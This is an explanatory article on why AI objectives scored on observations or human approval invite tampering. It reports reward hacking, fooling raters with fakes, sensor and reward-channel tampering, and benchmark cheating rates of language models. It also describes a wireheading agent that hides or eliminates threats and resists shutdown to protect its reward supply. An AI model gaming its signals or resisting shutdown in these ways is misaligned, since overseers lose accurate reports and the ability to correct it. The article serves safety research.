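# Why AI objectives defined on observations or human approval lead back to hidden states of the world

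## Observations, hidden states and objectives

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that scores what a system does, and training or planning pushes the system towards higher scores. The system's designers have to base the score on information that is available, such as a sensor reading or a rater's verdict, but they usually care about something that this information only indicates. For example, a hospital uses charts to judge whether its patients are well, and a software company uses tests to judge whether its programs are correct. Researchers in AI safety ask what a very capable system will do when the score can differ from what the designers want. One line of argument concludes that designers must ultimately state their goals in terms of features of the world that nobody observes directly. Most of the terms in this argument come from control theory and the mathematics of planning.

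### An agent in a partly hidden world

An agent is anything, conscious or not, that repeatedly takes in an input, picks an action and receives a score. The input is an *observation*, such as a camera image or a number on a wire. The *state* is how the world is at that moment, whether or not anything reveals it. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard framework for an agent that receives observations instead of the state, the *partially observable* (sometimes "partially observed") *Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In the paper's motivating example, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to an office robot.

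Take a household robot whose job is to keep the living room warm.

- The state S covers the air temperature and everything else that bears on what happens next: whether a window is open, where the thermometer hangs, whether a lamp stands under it.
- The action A is what the robot does in one time step. It can turn the radiator up, shut a window or move a lamp.
- The observation O is the thermometer reading, which depends on the state: O = O(S).
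- The reward R is a number that the robot receives at each step.

The last part of the definition is a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities can't depend on anything earlier (the "Markov" property), so S has to include the open window as well as the temperature. In the 1998 version, the observation is also partly random and can depend on the last action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the simpler form O = O(S). In both versions, the robot cannot in general work out the state from the observation. A reading of 21 °C could come from a warm room or from a cold room with a lamp under the thermometer.

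The robot chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that takes everything the robot has observed and done so far and returns an action or a probability for each action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines the aim as finding the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), the sum of rewards over all time steps.

The reward in that formula is a function of the true state. A mathematician can write down such a function, but a robot in a living room needs a number that some device or person has computed from the available evidence. Zhu takes the reward function as given and adds in a footnote that designing one is an engineering problem in itself. Everitt and colleagues study this difficulty. They distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind, from the *observed* reward, which a physical process produces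 using sensors and a program. A *signal* is any observation used to score a system, and the *intended goal* is what the designers want to be true in the world.

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's policy through trial and error to increase its expected total reward. The designer supplies the reward, and the method finds behaviour that earns it, with or without building an explicit model of the environment.

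Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one. People compare pairs of behaviours, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the AI to maximise that function. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the human rater as someone who sees only observations, forms a belief about the states behind them, and judges by that belief.

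### What an objective takes as input

An objective is a function, and every function has a *domain*, the set of things it accepts as input. The wish that the living room be warm can turn into at least three different functions:

- over thermometer readings: full marks when the display shows 20 °C or more;
- over an occupant's reports: full marks when the person on the sofa, if asked, answers that the room is warm;
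- over the temperature itself: full marks when the air is at 20 °C or more.

These three functions usually agree, and people rarely specify which one they mean. They differ when the thermometer's battery dies in a warm room, or when the occupant has a fever or is too polite to complain. An objective over readings gives the same score to any two states s and s′ that produce the same reading, O(s) = O(s′), however different the two rooms are. Likewise, an objective over the occupant's reports gives the same score to any two states that produce the same report. Only the third function can separate such states, and it needs an input that the robot does not receive.

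A utility function's input can be more than a single observation, such as one thermometer reading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) starts from an agent whose utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each *history*, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. A history contains far more information than one reading, but it still includes only what the agent has done or observed.

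Whether goals are defined over states or observations also changes what an agent has to know. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with three states and two actions. The first two states look identical to the agent, and reaching the third takes both actions. An agent with no memory that always responds to the same observation with the same action never gets there, but one that picks actions at random gets there with probability one. An agent can therefore meet a goal over states by acting at random for long enough, and Cifuentes points out that, in general, it can do so without knowing it. In the living room, for example, a robot with no thermometer might leave the radiator on and succeed without ever finding out. If goals are instead defined over observations, and every state looks the same, an agent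 can achieve them perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world. Similarly, a robot scored on a thermometer stuck at 21 °C gets a perfect score even when the house is freezing.

### World models and belief states

A *world model* is a system's or a person's internal account of how hidden states produce observations and respond to actions. Zhu notes that the term is used for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) defines it much more narrowly, as a partially observed decision process without the reward function. The narrow definition is useful because it separates how the world works from what anyone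 wants from it. The same model of the living room can serve an objective about warmth, electricity bills or the thermometer display.

Engineers build explicit world models into some systems, and whether other systems have one is partly a mathematical question. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proved, for fully observed environments, that an agent which does nearly as well as possible on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an approximate model of its environment. The proof uses a kind of betting game. Suppose an experimenter wants to recover the probability p that the radiator starts when the agent switches it on. The agent's goal is to bet correctly, with its first move, on whether the radiator will start at most k times in the next n tries or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. As the experimenter raises k, the agent's choice flips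 near k = pn, which reveals p with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The 2025 paper left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes extended the result to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random, provided the agent reaches each such goal with more than half the best attainable probability. The extension also requires the goals to be about the true states. The guarantee does not cover goals about observations, and Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world one could still recover from the agent's choices in that case. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that the theorem proves the policy contains the model but does not establish what the agent uses it for.

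Since the state is hidden, an agent has to keep a running estimate of it to act well. This estimate, the *belief state*, summarizes what the agent infers about the hidden state from its past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues represent it as a probability for every possible state. They illustrate it with a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with the goal at square 3. The other three squares look alike. The agent can move east or west, but one time in ten it goes the wrong way. If a wall blocks its move, it stays where it is. At the start, it gives squares 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third each.

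| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east, no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After moving east again, no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent has seen the same blank square each time, but it is now fairly sure where it is. If it had been in square 2, it would most likely have stepped onto the goal, so not seeing the goal is evidence that it is in square 4. The agent updates its belief in two steps. It first calculates how likely its action was to take it to each square, summing over all the squares it might have been in. It then multiplies each square's probability by the chance of the new observation there, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The resulting belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on where it is now, so the agent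 can forget the history.

In a large learned system, the belief state may be very different from a list of labelled probabilities. Everitt and colleagues also count the internal state of a recurrent neural network as a belief state. Such a network carries numbers forward from one time step to the next, and these numbers can summarise the past well enough for the system's own predictions even when no human knows how to interpret them.

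### Latent for whom?

A variable is *latent*, or hidden, when an observer can only infer it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the term exactly for an agent making a decision. The variables the agent can immediately access are observable, and all others are latent at that decision. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on the observer and the moment.

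Their historical example is the planet Neptune. Astronomers had followed Uranus since its discovery in 1781 and found irregularities in its orbit that Newton's law of gravitation could not fully explain, but that a more distant planet would. By 1845 Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge were independently calculating where that planet should be. On the night of 23–24 September 1846 Johann Gottfried Galle pointed a telescope at the Berlin Observatory to the place Le Verrier had given and found the planet about one degree away, according to NASA's *175 Years Ago*. Until that night Neptune was a latent variable in the astronomers' model. They inferred its position from its effect on Uranus, and they could argue about that position and be wrong about it. Galle could then observe Neptune, but it remained latent for anyone without a telescope because it is too faint for the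 naked eye.

How well an observer infers a hidden state depends on its model as well as its data. Several astronomers, starting with Galileo in 1612, saw Neptune before it was identified as a planet, but took it for something else because it moved so slowly against the background stars. They received its light but had no model with an eighth planet in it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera images and laser range measurements to a human operator. The drone's system and the operator receive the same data, and the objects around the drone are latent for both. But the operator can't interpret the laser points, so the system may have much better estimates of the objects' size and distance.

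The people who give feedback during training are observers too, so developers cannot score an answer directly against a variable they cannot observe.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the formal work on these questions uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are drawings of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the utility or reward that the agent maximises, and circles (chance nodes) for everything else. A solid arrow marks a causal influence. A dotted arrow into a square marks information that the agent has when it decides. For the living room, the central part of the diagram is a single chain:

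heating action → air temperature → thermometer reading → reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for when an agent may have reason to influence a variable X as a means to reward. X must lie on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from a decision to a reward. The air temperature passes this test. The weather outside affects the room but fails, because the robot cannot change it. The hallway temperature also fails if the reward does not depend on it. The radiator may well warm the hallway, but no arrow leads from there to the reward.

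Some paths from an observation to the reward run through the agent's own later decisions. If they all do, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative, as when the robot wipes dust off the thermometer display to read it.

Everitt and colleagues conclude, in the paper on reward tampering, that a diagram can rule out such an incentive but cannot establish that one exists. An arrow from X to Y means that Y can depend on X, but Y may not depend on X under the actual probabilities. Even where a path exists, a given system may not be capable enough to exploit it. Ruling incentives out is still very useful to a designer. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training that combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, uses the test to compare two agents. The diagram for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has paths to reward through every later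 state, while the MONA agent's diagram has none through states after the current step.

In another diagram, Friedl and colleagues represent a hypothetical AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to each of them, and a good system could make a decent guess at the sunshine. The developers have the same measurements and no record of sunshine. They can ask the system about sunshine, and may care about it more than about any of the measurements, but they cannot make the reward depend directly on it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. This raises the question of whether designers who can reward a system only for what they observe must ultimately state its goal in terms of things they do not observe.

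## The argument step by step

The case for answering yes has five premises.

1. The intended goal is a function V of the hidden state s. In the living room, V(s) is 1 if the air is at 20 °C or above, and 0 if it is colder.
2. The signal is a function of the state and of a measuring process, R = m(s, k), where k is the condition of the thermometer, camera or rater.
3. Some states that the agent can reach produce the same signal but differ in V.
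4. The agent's actions influence which of these states comes about.
5. A stronger optimizer finds more routes to the signal that bypass the goal. It may be stronger because it searches longer, has a better world model or can act in more ways.

The measuring process, including any lamp under the thermometer, is part of the world, so it is simplest to count k as part of s and write R(s) for the signal the whole state produces.

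### Two states with the same signal

Call the warm room s and the cold room with the lamp s′, both with a reading of 21 °C. For any rule f that turns the signal into a score,

f(R(s)) = f(21) = f(R(s′)), although V(s) = 1 and V(s′) = 0.

No choice of f ranks the warm room above the cold one, because f receives the same number in both. This is true whether f is a simple threshold or a neural network with a trillion parameters. If the readings are noisy but two states produce every reading with the same probability, any rule still gives both states the same expected score. Two whole histories of signals can coincide in the same way.

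Adding instruments reduces the number of world states that produce the same signal. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine a system that is meant to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button check whether it has done so. The system could instead hold a printed picture in front of the camera, put a rock on the scale and trick the person. The readings would match those from a real sandwich, but they would stop matching if the system moved the camera. A score that includes future readings could distinguish the two cases, unless the system had plugged its inputs into a simulation (a "delusion box") that faked those readings too. Taylor et al. doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will work for highly capable systems. They would prefer a system to learn a goal that gives a low score to fooling all the sensors at once.

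Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well a system can do by inferring V from the signals instead of taking them at face value. In their model, a corruption function can turn the true reward in any state into a different observed reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world, there is another where each state's true reward is 1 − r instead of r, and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. It follows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy, where regret is the shortfall in true reward from the best policy for the world the agent is in.

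In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot can't tell which reward is false, the one in the shower or the one for baking cakes. The proof allows every possible corruption function, which removes any connection between observed and true reward. The paper calls the result unsurprising. Its positive results assume that designers can guarantee that the rewards in some states are correct, such as those in the laboratory, and can limit how many other states are corrupt.

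Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to a supervisor who sees only the text of a model's answers. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one world the study exists, and in another there is no such researcher. If checking takes more resources than the supervisor has, the same plausible answer earns the same reward in both worlds, so the reward cannot teach the model to answer in the first and decline in the second. Mason and Anand propose also showing the supervisor how uncertain the model was about each word as it wrote. This measure scored 0.757 at detecting errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The remedy makes premise 3 false for the states in question, and Mason and Anand limit their case for it to standard training.

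### The apricot on the plate

If two states only score equally, an agent might still choose the good one. In *Environmental goals*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the early AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of how the choice can go wrong. Designers want a system to put one apricot on a plate. The system sees the room through a camera, and a human observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as presses coincide with apricots, learning to earn presses is the same as learning to supply apricots.

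The reward arrives through a chain of causes: apricot → observer's judgement → button → channel → reward. The entry lists four ways to get the reward without an apricot, each of which interferes with a different step in the chain.

| Route | What the system changes | Part of the measurement that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Make cheap fake apricots | What the observer believes | The rater |
| Take control of the button | What causes a press | The input to the reward channel |
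| Alter how presses become percepts | The link from button to system | The sensor |
| Take control of the reward channel | The number that arrives | The reward itself |

Arbital traces all four to the same cause. The designers intended a real apricot to be the only effective way to get the reward, but they trained the system on the reward. Fixing one link does not protect the later ones. For example, a botanist would be harder to fool with plastic fruit than most observers, but would not help if a motor were attached to the button.

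An invented example shows when the two objectives lead to different actions. Suppose the system can always deliver a real apricot. Because the observer sometimes looks away, they press the button for a real apricot with probability 0.90. They press it for a fake with probability q.

| | Real apricot | Fake, q = 0.40 | Fake, q = 0.89 | Fake, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected presses per trial | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
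| Apricots on the plate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While q is below 0.90, a system that maximises presses delivers real apricots every time, so nobody watching could tell it apart from a system that maximises apricots. If the system gets better at making fakes and q rises to 0.99, the press-maximiser switches to fakes. In every hundred trials, presses then rise from 90 to 99 and real apricots fall from 100 to none. The signal now ranks the fake above the real apricots, which is worse than a tie. The change is abrupt, since the system still delivered real apricots every time at q = 0.89. If a fake saved effort worth 0.05 of a press, the switch would come at q = 0.85 instead.

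Hacking can also become the better option because solving the task properly yields less reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied small language models that went back to hacking their reward after a period of solving tasks properly. The experimenters capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner the two models they tested returned to hacking. With an easier mix of tasks and no cap, one of the two never returned to it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that, for most models and games, hacking became more frequent as the task got harder.

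### Restricted actions, then wider ones

Arbital also turns the apricot story into a small formal model. The hidden state at each time step is a list of variables E₁ to Eₙ, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. S is the camera image, R is the reward and A is the agent's action. The image depends on the hidden variables, the reward depends on the hidden variables and the action, and the action helps determine the next hidden state.

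At first, the designers restrict the actions, for instance by clipping every number the agent outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range the agent can change only the first m hidden variables. The others stay at zero, so R = E₁. The designers then widen the range. The remaining variables, one of which might represent a motor on the button, can now take other values. Some of these values produce reward even when E₁ is 0, and do so more easily than apricots do.

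In the restricted phase, the goals "make E₁ equal 1" and "make R equal 1" lead to the same action in every situation. A million flawless trials therefore give no more evidence than ten about which goal the agent has learned. The goals lead to different actions only in situations that the restricted phase left out. The training data don't settle whether the agent will switch, so that depends on how the learning method generalises. Yudkowsky expects that current methods would produce an agent that switches, and presents the model as an untested proposal.

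Experiments with badly specified rewards provide related evidence. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) varied what it calls optimization power, the range of policies an agent can effectively search. This range depends on model size, training time, and the actions and observations available. In four of the paper's settings, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell sharply when optimization power reached a threshold. Extrapolating from the results below the threshold would not have predicted the fall.

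Arbital sets strict conditions for a solution to the apricot model. The agent must use its wider range of actions to supply apricots more effectively, since otherwise designers could pass the test by switching off learning. No part of the camera image may stay perfectly correlated with E₁, because the agent could then have learned to pursue that part of the image instead of E₁. Designers might add a second channel, Q, that reports when a reward was fake, but the agent must at some point become able to interfere with Q as well, because a channel that no agent could ever interfere with would assume the problem away.

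The entry suggests two approaches. The first is to identify E₁ as a cause of the data while the agent is still passive, then have the agent optimise that cause. The second is to repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions with Q switched on, then turn Q off and see whether the agent still avoids tampering. Yudkowsky thought the second approach was much closer to something researchers could try, but worried that the agent might learn only not to tamper with the button, and so might stop pursuing apricots if somebody else tampered with it.

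### Do stronger optimizers use more of these routes?

Part of premise 5 is simple mathematics. Adding plans to the set an agent can search never lowers the highest signal it can reach or removes a route it already had. The empirical evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems exploit their signals more often.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time on one set. But the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on held-out tests. More capable models had a smaller gap between the two, though even the strongest had one. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%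 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The apricot numbers suggest one reason for the disagreement. *ImpossibleBench* gives no reward for honest work, so a signal-maximiser gains by cheating however poor its fakes are. In *SpecBench*, a better programmer can often earn the reward by writing the correct program. Greater capability makes both honest work and cheating more rewarding, but premise 5 covers only one of them.

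Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a formal reason to expect the dishonest routes to multiply. They describe the quality of an agent's work along N dimensions, of which the evaluation captures fewer than N. Different work must then sometimes receive the same evaluation, as premise 3 requires. The agent divides limited effort between the dimensions. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour in place of the designers' goal. The agent then gives each unmeasured dimension (1 − λ) times the weight its designers would give it, so it tends to put too little effort into those dimensions. The theorem assumes that λ is above zero, so it does not show that training must produce such an agent.

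Wang and Huang also assume that tools add dimensions both individually and in pairs. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluation team that could check five dimensions per tool (an invented rate) would cover at most 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang conjecture, with a partial analysis, that above some level of capability an agent benefits from degrading the evaluation itself. The apricot system passes a similar threshold when q exceeds 0.90.

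### A theorem about proxy objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy reward safe. The agent maximises a proxy r̂, while the designer cares about a true reward r*. Performance counts as catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V†. Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires

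I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that chance is highest. ε is slightly above the true reward that an agent would get by optimising a reward function chosen with no information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, and then enough alternatives that the agent can reach one of them.

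The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Rewards depend only on outcomes, and the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and maximises the proxy exactly.
- The true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides.
- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. A second theorem lets the designer sort outcomes into groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups.

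An agent that acts at random is fairly safe in this model. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world.

The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 300 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by suggesting that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The bound also depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the designer cares only whether there is an apricot on the plate, outcomes fall into two groups. A capable agent can reach either group almost at will, so p is close to 1 and the multiplier nearly disappears. The theorem is most worrying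 for complicated goals that examples do little to clarify.

The theorem also covers failures that don't involve measurement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats tampering with the reward process as a special case of optimising a proxy. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the true reward and the proxy take the same input. Their example is a coding agent whose outcomes are sequences of future observations, such as prompts and logs, so the designer's preferences are also over observations. The proxy fails because it contains too little information about what the designer wants, and a proxy over hidden states could fail for the same reason. They also imagine the agent running a power grid. It exploits an incomplete proxy when it reduces the outage count by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, and it tampers with measurement when it passes its simulation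 tests by changing the simulator.

A third theorem shows that a proxy with very little information can still do better than the uninformed baseline if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when designers keep updating the proxy, or when they train a system and then freeze its parameters before deployment.

### Three claims that need different premises

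Writers often treat three conclusions as one. The weakest is that *signal objectives fail under strong optimization*. It needs all five premises and two more: the system must actually pursue the signal, and a false route must score higher than the honest one, as it does once q passes 0.90. Someone can accept this conclusion and respond by keeping optimization weak, without specifying a goal over hidden states.

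A stronger claim is that *the target must be specified over hidden states*. The logical part of this claim follows from premises 1 to 3, because a target that ranks the warm room above the cold one needs an input that differs between them, and the signal is the same in both. Premise 4 makes this matter in practice, because the agent can bring about the cold room. Premise 5 is unnecessary, since even a weak agent could find the lamp by chance. But the claim also assumes that designers are relying on the target to rule out the cold room. If they bolted down every lamp, the thermometer reading might be good enough.

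Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, uses the example of teaching a system what a strawberry is. The teacher shows it strawberries, but the system receives pixels from a webcam. If it learns a concept defined on pixels, it can succeed by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of the webcam. The teacher wanted the concept to pick out the strawberry itself, which is one of the causes of the pixels.

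Even an objective defined on the causes of observations can pick out the wrong cause. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, supposes that a person labels examples by pressing a button. One day the person slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. That label fits "whatever gets the button pressed" but not "strawberry". The pressed button is also a state of the world, and it explains the labels at least as accurately as the intended cause does. If the system tests this hypothesis by pressing the button itself, it gets a positive label, which further supports the wrong hypothesis. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same problem in a system that first learns a world model and then learns its goal as a function of the model's states. If people label examples of bridge-building, "what humans label as building bridges" always fits the labels at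 least as well as "building bridges" does.

The most ambitious claim is that *every reduction of alignment inherits this need*. A reduction is a proposal that solving one core subproblem, such as getting a system to report what it knows, would solve alignment as a whole. The five premises describe one agent with one signal, so they cannot prove a claim about all reductions. The claim also requires that each reduction depend, at some step, on a target that distinguishes between states with the same signal. Showing this takes a general proof or a check of each proposal, and a single proposal that stayed safe without such a target would refute the claim.

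## Wireheading and sensor tampering

In the apricot story, a system that takes over the reward channel is *wireheading*, because it controls the reward itself or the mechanism that computes it. Altering how button presses become percepts is *sensor tampering*, because it changes the link between the world and the measurement. Writers on wireheading often compare it to an experiment on rats.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that a rat would work to receive electric current through a wire in its brain. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's description of a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours. The experimenters put it in a T-shaped maze with food in both arms and stimulated its brain when it reached a point halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always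 stopped there, never reaching the food.

Rats differed in how persistently they stimulated themselves. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes one with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times in a one-hour session and about the same number of times in a 24-hour session. The comparison with AI is also loose because the experimenters installed the wire and the rat only had to press the pedal. For AI, the question is whether a system that could make its own shortcut would have a reason to use it.

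### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this question with four idealised agents. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with every environment a computer program could produce and gives each one a prior weight. It drops the environments that its observations contradict and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but it is still useful to study because it finds the best strategy for its objective, so any odd behaviour comes from the objective and not from poor planning.

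Ring and Orseau split the agent's world into an inner environment and a *delusion box* between it and the agent. At each step, the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program that defines d and an ordinary action in the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box sufficiently likely. With such a box, the household robot could turn every thermometer reading into 21 °C.

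The four agents differ in what gives them utility and in how they weigh the future.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in the latest observation | Sets the reward to its maximum at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal |
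| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of the next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

Let P be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth more than P per step. Honest work is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if it would yield the maximum reward when there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds if honest work yields 0.5, and about 0.91 if it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work can delay the switch, but prevents it only if that reward is already the maximum.

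The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower P. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so it compares the length of the fake with the length of the real task. If the fake takes one step and the real task takes eleven, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The agent never alters its utility function, which is a rule applied to observations, but uses the box to supply observations that satisfy it.

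The prediction-seeking agent has a similar reason to use the box. It makes many prediction errors while learning a complicated world, and it can avoid them by using the box to give itself a constant signal.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environments that still fit its history h, so it gains when an observation rules out environments. It wrote the box's program, so it can't learn anything from the output about the world beyond the box. Using the box can't bring ρ(h) below the combined weight of all the environments that contain a box, while looking at the inner environment can bring it down towards the smaller weight of the one true environment. Ring and Orseau argue this only informally, and only for a version of the agent that already knows how the true environment works, though they expect the learning version to behave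 similarly.

This result is an exception to the claim that objectives over observations always lead to tampering. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on its history, not on any hidden state, yet the agent gains nothing by faking that history. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, the exception arises because an agent can't inform itself by making things up, and goals about warm rooms or apricots don't share this feature. A knowledge-seeking robot would also break the living-room window if that were the most informative action.

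Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, so that an agent using the box has something to lose. In a simple case, the agent can have only two programs, its original one and a "simpleton" that sets the reward to zero forever. Here the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only objective is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the box, for example by hiding or eliminating threats. A wireheading system therefore wouldn't necessarily be passive, since people who might switch it off would threaten its supply of reward.

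### Rewriting the function or faking its inputs

Everitt and colleagues (2021) divide reward tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. The *implemented reward function* is usually a computer program that takes in information about the state and returns a number. An agent commits *reward function tampering* if it changes this program, its output or the feedback that trains it, and *input tampering* if it instead gives the program false information. In one of their hypothetical examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They also class the delusion box as input tampering.

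They illustrate both kinds with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. In the version with a modifiable reward function, the agent receives

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each Θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by stepping on a particular tile. Another tile represents the user, who sets both Θs to their intended values when the agent visits. The two values start out swapped, so the function rewards rocks.

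| Goal area contains | Initial function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Intended function (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans optimally sets both numbers to +1 and then collects everything. The grid's rules allow this, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it counts as tampering only because the designers regard those two tiles as the reward function and expect the agent to leave them alone.

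In the version with modifiable inputs, the reward function is fixed, but it counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area instead of using the true state. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and it can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to a camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, and it doesn't need to move the real diamond to do this.

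To put this in a causal influence diagram, they add a variable for the *observation function*, which determines how the relevant features of the world appear in the observation. Two paths now lead from the agent's action to its reward:

action → state → observation → reward

action → observation function → observation → reward

The designers intended the first path. Because the second also exists, Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function (Claim 6). An *instrumental goal* is an event that the agent can bring about and that increases its reward. The diagram alone cannot establish that this goal exists, but counting the diamonds on the grid confirms that it does.

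Some changes to the observation are harmless, such as the change in a robot's camera image when it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if it takes the relation between the observation and the relevant features outside the range the designers intended. Putting a printed photograph in front of the lens counts, even though the camera still works and shows the photograph accurately. Whether a sensor misreports depends on what it is supposed to report, so even the definition of input tampering refers to a feature of the world behind the observation.

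### Judging plans by the present reward function

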